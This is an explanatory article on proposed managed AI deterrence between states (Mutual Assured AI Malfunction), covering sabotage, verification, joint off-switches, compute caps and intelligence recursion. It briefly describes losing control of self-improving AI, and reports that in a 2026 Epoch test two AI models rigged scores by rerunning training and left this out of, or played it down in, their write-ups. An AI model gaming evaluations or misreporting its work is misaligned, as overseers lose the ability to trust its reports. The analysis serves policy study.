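# Managed AI deterrence between states, with monitoring and jointly controlled off-switches

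## What is a managed AI deterrence regime?

A managed AI deterrence regime is a proposed arrangement between rival states to keep any one of them from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such regime exists today. Under one, each state would know that its rivals could disable an AI project that threatened them. Agreed rules, monitoring and shared means of shutdown would support this deterrence, so that states would not have to rely on spying and unilateral threats alone.

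The idea grew out of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They claimed that great powers would act if a rival tried to build superintelligence. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, and much of the reasoning starts from it.

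### Deterrence and mutual assured destruction

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an action by convincing them that it would do them too much harm or is too unlikely to succeed. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the deterring side communicates a red line, threatens consequences for anyone who crosses it, and has to make that threat credible.

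Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, described the nuclear version in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967). He said the United States deterred attack by keeping an "assured-destruction capability", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The capability had to be real, and the other side had to believe in it. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons at the time, and McNamara estimated that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He intended never to allow the Soviet Union a "first-strike capability", by which he meant the ability to eliminate America's retaliatory forces, not just to attack first. When both sides can retaliate even after a surprise attack, neither can start a nuclear war and survive it. This condition is called mutual assured destruction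 (MAD).

MAD took work to maintain, because a missile defence good enough to stop a weakened retaliation would have undone it. Planners on both sides knew this. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara assessed how a very extensive Soviet missile defence would affect the American threat, and recommended new submarine missiles and devices for getting past interceptors. At a summit in June 1967, he explained to a bemused Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, why missile defences were destabilising, as the National Security Archive recalls in *Strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021). Five years later the two countries limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

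Much of that machinery is now gone. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. Anyone who proposes nuclear arms control as the model for AI has to account for this decline.

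### Why a monopoly on superintelligence would alarm rivals

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents the core of the argument as a dilemma. A state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and puts everyone's security at risk if it loses control.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that if a state keeps control of its AI, sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers would let it develop and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. The pace matters more in their account than any particular weapon. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that helps to locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or that produces a working defence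 against ballistic missiles. Either would give a state something close to the first-strike capability that McNamara was determined to rule out.

The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), doubts this. He argues that states could thwart such schemes with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Fearon may well be right about submarines, but the case for MAIM only requires that a government cannot rule the danger out. The paper points out that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

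*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines what it would take for the United States, as the leading state, to make a believable promise of restraint, and finds obstacles at nearly every step. Nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably refuse certain kinds of request, and whoever holds the system can easily undo the training that makes it refuse. Methods for proving to an outsider what a system will or won't do are immature, and the United States would want to keep some of its work secret. Even with restrictions on the AI itself, a state could use it for ordinary research and then threaten its rivals with the resulting inventions.

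The other half of the dilemma is that a state could lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to a sudden lead is an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Humans would oversee little of this research and could end up with a system that has different goals from theirs and that they can no longer stop. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even the state's allies would be gravely concerned. The likelihood of losing control is contested. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

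These two fears call for different remedies. A rival that fears domination might settle for a share of the technology or a say in how its owner uses it. If the rival instead fears that no one will be able to control the technology, a share of it doesn't help. But loss of control would also endanger the state building the technology, so that state has its own reason to accept limits.

### What an AI project consists of

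Whether rivals could do anything about such a project depends on how developers build AI. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, specialised chips find good values for the weights by running the model on enormous amounts of data and adjusting them a little at a time to improve its performance. Compute means the chips and the calculations they perform. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Rendall and colleagues note that, for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved performance by using more data and compute. This is why the leading projects have become so large.

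The chips sit in data centres, which are industrial buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Developers need chips both to train a model and to run it, and with enough of them can run many copies at once. If an AI can do research, its copies could therefore fairly quickly do the work of a very large research staff.

A model's weights are a file, and someone who copies the file can run the model elsewhere, given suitable chips. Disabling a data centre therefore does not destroy a model that is also stored somewhere else, but it does remove the capacity to train the next model or to run the present one at scale. Most proposals for stopping a dangerous project focus on compute for this reason, and because large concentrations of chips, unlike a file, are expensive, easy to spot and slow to replace.

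### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because no one has to agree to it. The dilemma above gives states the motive, and they already have much of the means. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology, and military cyber units prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described the AI industry as easy to disrupt. They judged security at most AI companies to be lax, the largest data centres too big and too hot to put underground easily, and the supply chains for advanced chips so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A state could try to fix these weaknesses, but that would take years and slow the project it was meant to protect.

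That is fairly good evidence that states could interfere with a rival's project, but weaker evidence that they would, or that the prospect of interference would deter a determined government. Critics have attacked this part of the argument. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing how the world might look later, once more decision-makers took AI seriously, not how China was thinking in March 2025.

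The possible responses form an escalation ladder that rises in severity from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical attack on data centres, and finally broader hostilities that reach beyond AI. Hendrycks and colleagues use the word maiming for any attack that disables a rival's AI project, whatever the method. A ladder lets a state show alarm with a mild response while keeping harsher ones available, so its rival can still back down. Hendrycks considers physical strikes unnecessary because lesser measures would be enough, and the paper denies that it advocates attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will arrive at the threat of sabotage anyway, and ask how to make it less dangerous.

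MAIM could be very dangerous if left unmanaged. A government that can't see its rival's work clearly might strike too early, or strike a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja raise the possibility that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. So MAIM, like MAD, needs deliberate upkeep. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder explicit, so that each side knows which actions will provoke which responses. They also want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary uses of AI, and to let rivals see enough to tell the difference.

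They also want data centres built away from cities. Hendrycks compares this with "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, which means aiming at military bases and sparing populations. He cites the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed mutual inspection, as a precedent for giving up some secrecy for stability.

The least intuitive requirement for maintaining the regime is that states should not protect their AI projects too well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if leading projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack, a situation they call dangerously unstable. Without sabotage as an intermediate option, rivals would have to choose between watching a project advance and bombing it.

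### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Hendrycks says he chose the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD, and that the two have many differences. The largest is timing: a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state under MAIM acts beforehand to stop a project from being completed. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. States could therefore carry out some sabotage under MAIM and the regime would still count as working, whereas a single use of nuclear weapons would mean that MAD had failed.

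MAD and MAIM also require states to leave different things exposed. MAD is stable when each side's weapons are safe from attack but its society is vulnerable. In MAIM, the AI project itself must stay vulnerable, and planners should protect the surrounding population as much as they can.

Analysts can count missiles and bombers, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Assessments of what a given AI system can do are often wrong, so two governments looking at the same project may reach different conclusions about how close it is to upsetting the balance.

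Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that such differences weaken the proposal. They doubt, among other things, that a state could reliably retaliate or work out who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliatory deterrence, when repeated breakdowns stop a project whether or not its owner can identify the saboteur. The reply seems right on that narrow point. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that MAD's record is not evidence for MAIM, and they rest their case on the particular features of AI. They need MAIM to work for less time than MAD, which has to hold for as long as nuclear weapons exist. MAIM is supposed to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to something they can verify.

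MAIM would not replace MAD in the meantime. The United States and China would both still have nuclear weapons, which is why the upper rungs of the escalation ladder are so hazardous.

### From unilateral threats to shared institutions

Any version of MAIM requires finding out what a rival is building and being able to disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that states can do each of these alone or together, which gives four combinations.

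| | Each state alone | Several states together |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Espionage | Verification |
| Disabling a project | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

Institutionalising deterrence means moving from the left-hand column to the right. Verification would replace the partial information states get by spying with evidence that a state hands over and others can check. A joint off-switch is a mechanism, controlled by more than one state, for shutting down AI hardware or whole projects. It would give a worried government an option short of an attack.

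States need not adopt verification and a joint off-switch at the same time. Verification is useful even if sabotage remains the only penalty for cheating, because it makes states less likely to attack a harmless project by mistake. A joint off-switch without verification seems much less useful, since its controllers would have no agreed basis for deciding when to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a gradual shift, with verification at first supplementing espionage and sabotage. They say the minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty.

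Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the standoff should come before a negotiated halt, an order that people who favour a halt may find uncomfortable. In their view, wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt on development unless they can detect and stop violations, and states will not hurry to develop the means to do so without a strong reason, which the standoff provides. It is an open question whether the standoff would provide that reason or instead damage the relations that any agreement depends on. They see the standoff as temporary, and they conclude by describing a calmer period in which states might develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, having negotiated how to share the benefits.

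The paper mentions joint off-switches but doesn't specify who would hold the keys, what exactly would switch off, or how a state could be sure that the mechanism would work against a rival and not be misused against itself. It lists several verification measures, among them checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, but the detailed engineering comes from other work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, covers, for example, how two parties could each check the hardware and code that the other relies on. Off-switches are less developed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) found that AI companies were still building emergency brakes for their own systems and that no single button could shut off AI.

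## Does the threat of sabotage deter on its own?

Informal threats of sabotage would probably slow a rival's AI project and might steer it towards less dangerous methods, but they are much less likely to stop a determined government from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". That prediction is about the attackers, while deterrence depends on what the government they might attack expects to gain or lose by going ahead.

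### When a threat is enough

Suppose a government can either comply with its rivals' demand that it not pursue superintelligence, or make a secret bid for it. Let S be what complying is worth to the government, V what a successful bid is worth, and L what it is left with if rivals stop the bid. Let d be the chance that rivals detect the bid and stop it. On average the bid is worth (1 − d)V + dL. The threat deters the government when that figure is below S, which is the case when

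d > (V − S) / (V − L).

The top of the fraction is what the government gives up by complying, and the bottom is the difference in value between success and failure. The examples here use illustrative values of 100 for V and 20 for S, since nobody has measured what superintelligence would be worth to a state. If a failed bid leaves the government at −20, the threshold for d is 80/120, or 0.67. If failure leaves it at −100, the threshold drops to 0.40. But if failure leaves it at 20, the threshold is 1, and no chance of failure short of certainty will deter the government, because failing leaves it no worse off than complying.

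The threat of sabotage deters a government only to the extent that the government believes it. A rival's secret ability to sabotage therefore adds no deterrence, while demonstrating that ability might show the target which weakness to fix. According to *Against racing to AGI*, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can work only if the main decision-makers already believe that going ahead with AI development would bring sabotage or escalation.

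The model is crude, and treats a government as one calm decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes. David Abecassis of MIRI notes that leaders are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment could deter them even when the gamble is worth taking on average. But he adds that leaders in a crisis may take risks they would normally refuse, and that a government that relies on private firms may let them continue because it fears that interfering would make it lose the race.

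Still, the model helps sort the objections. Most are reasons to think d would be low, and one is a reason to think L would be too close to S.

### Whether rivals could see enough

Rivals can't stop a project they haven't noticed, and Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they could easily miss one. Chips, compute and data centres are the easiest to watch, but new algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much and are harder to see from outside. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American developers were using for leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

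The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek approached, at low cost, a level that others had already reached. A project that pulled far ahead of everyone would probably need a great many chips. The example does show that an intelligence service can watch an industry closely and still misjudge it.

Arnold also thinks China has the easier job, because security at American companies is lax, while leading Chinese firms work closely with a state that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. If so, d is higher for an American project than for a Chinese one. The same informal threat would then restrain the United States more than China, which would give Washington little reason to welcome the arrangement.

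Spying also provokes countermeasures. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its work too, so the rival tightens security and may spread false reports that it is further behind. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, deterrence by sabotage requires security at the main projects to stay within a narrow range, strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere.

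In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They say the race to superintelligence causes the problem, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would reduce it. This is a fair defence of a managed regime against an unmanaged race, but it doesn't show that informal deterrence works. The transparency measures they propose are among the institutions that informal deterrence lacks, and a government that expects to escape notice will not be deterred, whatever the source of the secrecy.

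### Premature attacks

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, worried more that governments would act too soon. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Nobody would know when a rival's work had become dangerous, so each side would study the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

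Mazarr has two further objections that bear on d. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack. On that view, a threatened government has a reason to hurry, because its d falls to zero once it reaches superintelligence.

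The first objection assumes that an attacker would have to destroy most of a country's AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja envisage attacks only on the few very large sites that a leading project would need, and they expect lesser measures to come first. The second objection is harder to dismiss. Its strength depends on how long a recursion would take, which they estimate at months to years.

MAIM's proponents also attribute the general risk of premature attack to the AI race rather than to MAIM. They argue that MAIM would reduce this risk by having states discuss their red lines and begin with mild responses. But they accept that escalation is unavoidable among rational states with no cooperative measures. They thereby concede most of what the RAND critics need in order to show that threats alone are a poor basis for peace.

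Published opinion varies widely on how likely states are to attack at all. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a RAND team led by Burdette at the low end. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) discusses a RAND study of preventive attack and concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who briefs a government, because leaders won't make credible threats to stop superintelligence unless they believe in it, but that belief may also lead them to start a war.

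### Aggression or self-defence

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, one that other states could consider an act of war, and that threatening the project is a proportionate way to preserve some balance of power. They expect opinion to follow strategic reality, as it did with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

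A threat can be both coercive and defensive. The case for self-defence is strong if a state really is attempting a recursion that could let it dominate everyone else, or that it might lose control of, since a state can endanger others without intending harm. But outsiders would seldom know that this was happening. They would see a company training a larger model in a commercial data centre. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people consider such training normal and legitimate, and consider missile strikes on data centres unacceptable.

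The state making the threat also has to act defensively rather than race ahead itself. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. He thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own work in exchange for an American slowdown.

This dispute affects d. If other countries see an attack as aggression, the attacker faces sanctions, lost allies or retaliation, so the target has less reason to take the threat seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that attitudes will change, but under informal deterrence each government decides for itself when self-defence begins. A rule both sides had accepted beforehand would make it much easier to tell who had broken the agreement, though it would not end every argument.

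### Attribution and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible on its way and traceable to its sender. The victim's weapons survive it, and a retaliatory strike gets through. The weapons stay under their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that each feature is either missing or doubtful for AI. Identifying a saboteur would be especially hard, since an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits.

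The reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution is correct if the aim is only to make the project fail. But Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that early, mild attacks serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line, and a warning is of little use to a government that doesn't know who sent it. A state that wants inspections or a halt in return for stopping its sabotage will have to admit to the sabotage, which exposes it to punishment.

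The prospect of such punishment is the more serious difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar example to show that vague threats can deter. They note that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. If such hints protect the grid, they could also protect a data centre from sabotage.

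Some Americans want to strengthen that protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Each such commitment is meant to deter the attacks that MAIM relies on to restrain the United States, so it makes a rival's threat of sabotage less believable.

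A formal comparison in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what an arrangement loses when it cannot rely on retaliation. Take a state that considers a nuclear first strike. The strike succeeds with probability π, the attack costs I to mount, and retaliation after a failure costs D. The strike is worth launching only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

A nuclear attack with a one-in-ten chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is more than nine times as large as the damage from retaliation, even if mounting the attack requires no resources. The more destructive nuclear war is, the larger the prize must be. In the paper's model of an AI race, whoever comes second can't punish a leader that has already succeeded. If the leader instead loses control of its AI, the disaster also harms the state that held back. A worse AI disaster therefore doesn't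 strengthen the incentive for restraint in the way that a worse nuclear war does.

The model assumes that the winner dominates completely, which many analysts doubt. Its lesson for MAIM still holds if the winner dominates somewhat less completely, as long as rivals cannot punish a bid after it succeeds. They then have to detect and stop it beforehand, and they may get only one chance.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. These are one analyst's guesses, and together they imply about a 25 percent chance that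 all three happen. The chance of the first two is 42 percent, so by his estimates an attack that causes such a delay is considerably more likely than one that also makes the United States back down.

### Whether a failed bid costs enough

Abecassis doubts that the threat of sabotage would outweigh the prize, even if rivals can see the project and are willing to act. He classes sabotage as deterrence by denial, which works by convincing a government that its bid will fail, rather than deterrence by punishment, which threatens wider losses. He expects sabotage to cause delay at most, because developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged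 each other covertly, and both kept going more slowly. He had not seen a scenario in which attacks of any kind halted development.

Sabotage that only delays an AI project is a weaker deterrent because the government can try again. If rivals stop each attempt with probability 0.67, and the attempts are independent, a government that tries three times has a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To make up for weak denial, rivals would have to threaten targets other than AI. Abecassis considers this far more dangerous than denial because it risks a general war.

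Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr went further, objecting that a government loses its programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers a maiming attack. In the model, this is the case in which L equals S, and they are right that no threat deters in that case, however good the spies and saboteurs are.

The two losses may not be equal. A government that halts keeps its data centres for other uses and avoids a confrontation, while one that loses a project to sabotage may also lose billions of dollars' worth of hardware. If this difference puts L at 10 and S stays at 20, the threshold is 80/90, or 0.89. Deterrence is then possible in principle, so the objection is slightly overstated. In practice, if sabotage takes little from the target beyond its project, it would have to succeed more often than any intelligence service could promise.

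Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats would be useful even against a state that races regardless. Rivals could tie their threats to the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, to push the state towards safer ones. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. And if it ignored every warning, other governments would know it was set on racing and could justify stronger measures.

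The model supports the first of these claims. If the government can also choose slower AI development, which its rivals tolerate and which is worth 50, then with L at −20 it will prefer that option to a recursion once d passes 50/120, or 0.42. For it to accept a full halt worth 20, d had to pass 0.67. A threat too weak to stop a project might therefore still change how the state carries it out, provided rivals can tell the two kinds of work apart and leave the slower one alone.

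Forcing the state to pay for protection can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Suppose protection costs 20 whether or not the bid succeeds. Even in the hardest case, where L would otherwise equal S, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.75. But protection also makes the project harder to see and stop, so d falls too. If d falls by more than the threshold does, the threat weakens deterrence. The third claim, that defiance would reveal hostile intentions, seems weak, because a government that sincerely fears attack would also harden its data centres.

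Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it foresaw a response like this. They may be right, but a response that severe relies on the most extreme steps of the escalation ladder, which would also hurt the threatening state and are the hardest to threaten credibly. Their argument that threats can slow and reshape a race is better supported than their argument that threats would prevent one.

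Much also depends on V, the value of a successful bid. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment offers total dominance. If a successful bid were worth 40 instead of 100, a penalty that left the government at −20 would deter it at a d of only 0.33. Mazarr concludes that the two countries should promise not to attack each other's AI projects and should make their own projects more resilient. His former co-author Mueller now takes a similar view. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry better able to survive disruption. These strategies suit a world in which no country can win outright. If one could, a government with a well-protected project would be very hard to deter.

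### What monitoring and penalties would have to achieve

The chance that rivals both detect a bid and stop it, d, is the probability that they detect it multiplied by the probability that they stop it once detected. The table shows how high the second probability would have to be when V is 100 and S is 20.

| What a failed bid leaves the state with (L) | Threshold for d | Success needed if monitors detect 90% of bids | Success needed if monitors detect 60% of bids |
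|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | Impossible | Impossible |
| −20 | 0.67 | 74% | Impossible |
| −100 | 0.40 | 44% | 67% |

Better monitoring cannot make up for a missing penalty, since even perfect detection would need to be paired with a perfect shutdown (top row). A moderate penalty allows for some error, but not for monitors who miss four bids in ten. The severe penalty makes mediocre monitoring workable in theory, but only if the cheating state believes that others will impose the penalty. That is harder to believe of a missile strike than of trade sanctions that many countries have agreed to in advance. A severe penalty also makes any false alarm more damaging to a state that has complied.

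Abecassis points out that informal deterrence is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to force rivals to accept inspection, but without inspection a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. He suggests starting with earlier activities that outsiders can observe more easily, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and a deliberately vague threat, then make both more precise through talks. Either approach could work, but both require rivals to start cooperating while they still know little about each other.

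Making compliance worth more also lowers the threshold. In this model, raising S, the payoff from complying, by a given amount always lowers the threshold more than reducing L, the payoff from a failed bid, by the same amount, as long as a failed bid already leaves a state worse off than complying. Starting from S at 20 and L at −20, a further penalty of 30 for a failed bid lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.53, while a benefit of 30 for complying lowers it to 0.42. Access to the gains from AI could supply such a benefit, and unlike a threat, it does not require anyone to risk a war.

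A state that complies also needs to know that its rivals are complying. Suppose it sees a one-in-four chance that a rival will cheat and win, which would give it a payoff of −100. Complying is then worth −10 on average instead of 20. A state whose own bid has failed faces the same risk, so L drops from −20 to −40. The threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.79, although neither the monitoring of this state nor the penalty for cheating has changed. Monitoring a rival therefore raises the rival's chance of being caught and also gives the monitoring state less reason to cheat.

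## Which AI projects would count as destabilising?

No single test would reliably pick out the dangerous projects. Rivals have the most reason to fear an intelligence recursion, but they could hardly see one from outside. Large chip clusters are much easier to see, but most of them do harmless work. Strategists and AI companies have suggested drawing a red line at a recursion, a cap on training compute, a cap on the size of a chip cluster, a measured level of capability, or secrecy and fortification. A workable regime would probably combine several of these and attach a different response to each.

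### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI on their own. The original example, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, is an AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace. Its owner puts 10,000 copies to work on better AI, which supplies as much labour as a million human researchers. Progress would speed up by far less than the increase in labour, because testing ideas takes experiments, which tie up chips. The paper supposes a tenfold speedup, which would still compress a decade of AI development into a year.

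The definition covers only "fully autonomous" research, so it excludes humans who use AI as an aid. Leading AI companies have moved a long way towards full autonomy. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the vast majority of people its author meets at these companies now write code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have AI check it too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later stages of training for a smaller model from a rather vague instruction. It also reports an estimate by OpenAI's rival Anthropic that humans make less than 10% of the decisions about direction in incremental research. In June 2026, however, Anthropic still maintained that no AI could design its own successor without human help.

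*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of whether AI could do a whole research project. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cut them off from the internet and asked them to invent a better way to improve a model after its initial training. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 percent of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Sol would have scored 35 percent if Epoch had ignored how much its method slowed training.

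Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data, but they still did not fully solve the task. This suggests that models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. The company Prime Intellect saw something similar in a narrower contest to speed up the training of a small model. Claude Fable 5 did much better than most rivals, but no model produced a fundamentally new method.

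One technique is a small sample of AI research, and Owen and Bye stress how fast the scores are rising, but their result suggests that "fully autonomous" marked a real difference in late 2026. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up and Sol left it out, so inspectors could not rely on an AI's own account of what it had contributed.

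The phrase is less useful as a tripwire, because a company could keep a few people approving proposals they had no time to understand, and its research would still count as AI-assisted. If those people stopped, outsiders would see no change. The danger comes from the pace of the work and the loss of oversight, and both can grow a great deal while some humans are still involved.

A regime could define destabilising projects by setting limits on measurable quantities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee those systems' actions, and how the company divides its compute. Spying on buildings would not reveal these figures, so a rival state would need the company's records and a reason to trust them.

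Even evaluators whom a company welcomes find it hard to measure how fast its AI is improving. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Inspectors from a rival state would probably get less access than METR did, and they would want a more certain estimate.

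Abecassis warns that a recursion might also take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months to years, but say that if it were faster, states could fall back on earlier red lines with wider safety margins. The most developed proposals for earlier lines concern compute.

### Caps on compute and cluster size

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at MIRI to halt progress towards superintelligence. It gives exact numbers, which they describe as best guesses that need further study.

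| Activity | Rule in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Slightly below the leading models of August 2025, which leaves a safety margin |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | Many powerful models are already public, so states can prevent large improvements to them but not their use |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval, using listed techniques only | Preserves some benefits of training while inspectors watch for danger |
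| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight | Models of this size have so far appeared harmless |
| Chip cluster faster than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only at a declared site | Few individuals own this much; 16 of these AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 |

Scher and colleagues would limit the compute used to train a model, although they would prefer to limit what the model can do. They chose compute because anyone with access to a project can count its operations, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

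The limits on training compute and cluster size reinforce each other. By one estimate, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A developer who hid a cluster just below the size limit could therefore reach the range that requires approval, but reaching the prohibited range would be impractically slow.

Outsiders can check a limit on cluster size more easily than a limit on training. A satellite can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Their limit of 16 chips is far below what a rival could enforce by watching from outside, so it depends on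 cooperation from the government whose territory holds the chips.

A developer could get around a cluster limit by scattering its chips, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, if fast connections link them, or if they work together on the same job. It also counts lower-precision operations in full, because a developer might otherwise use them to reduce its FLOP count.

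Better algorithms are harder to guard against because they weaken both limits without anyone breaking a rule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years. After a little over four years, it would take less than 10²², and its developer would not have to report it. The small cluster that needs two years to train this model today could do it in under a month after three years of progress.

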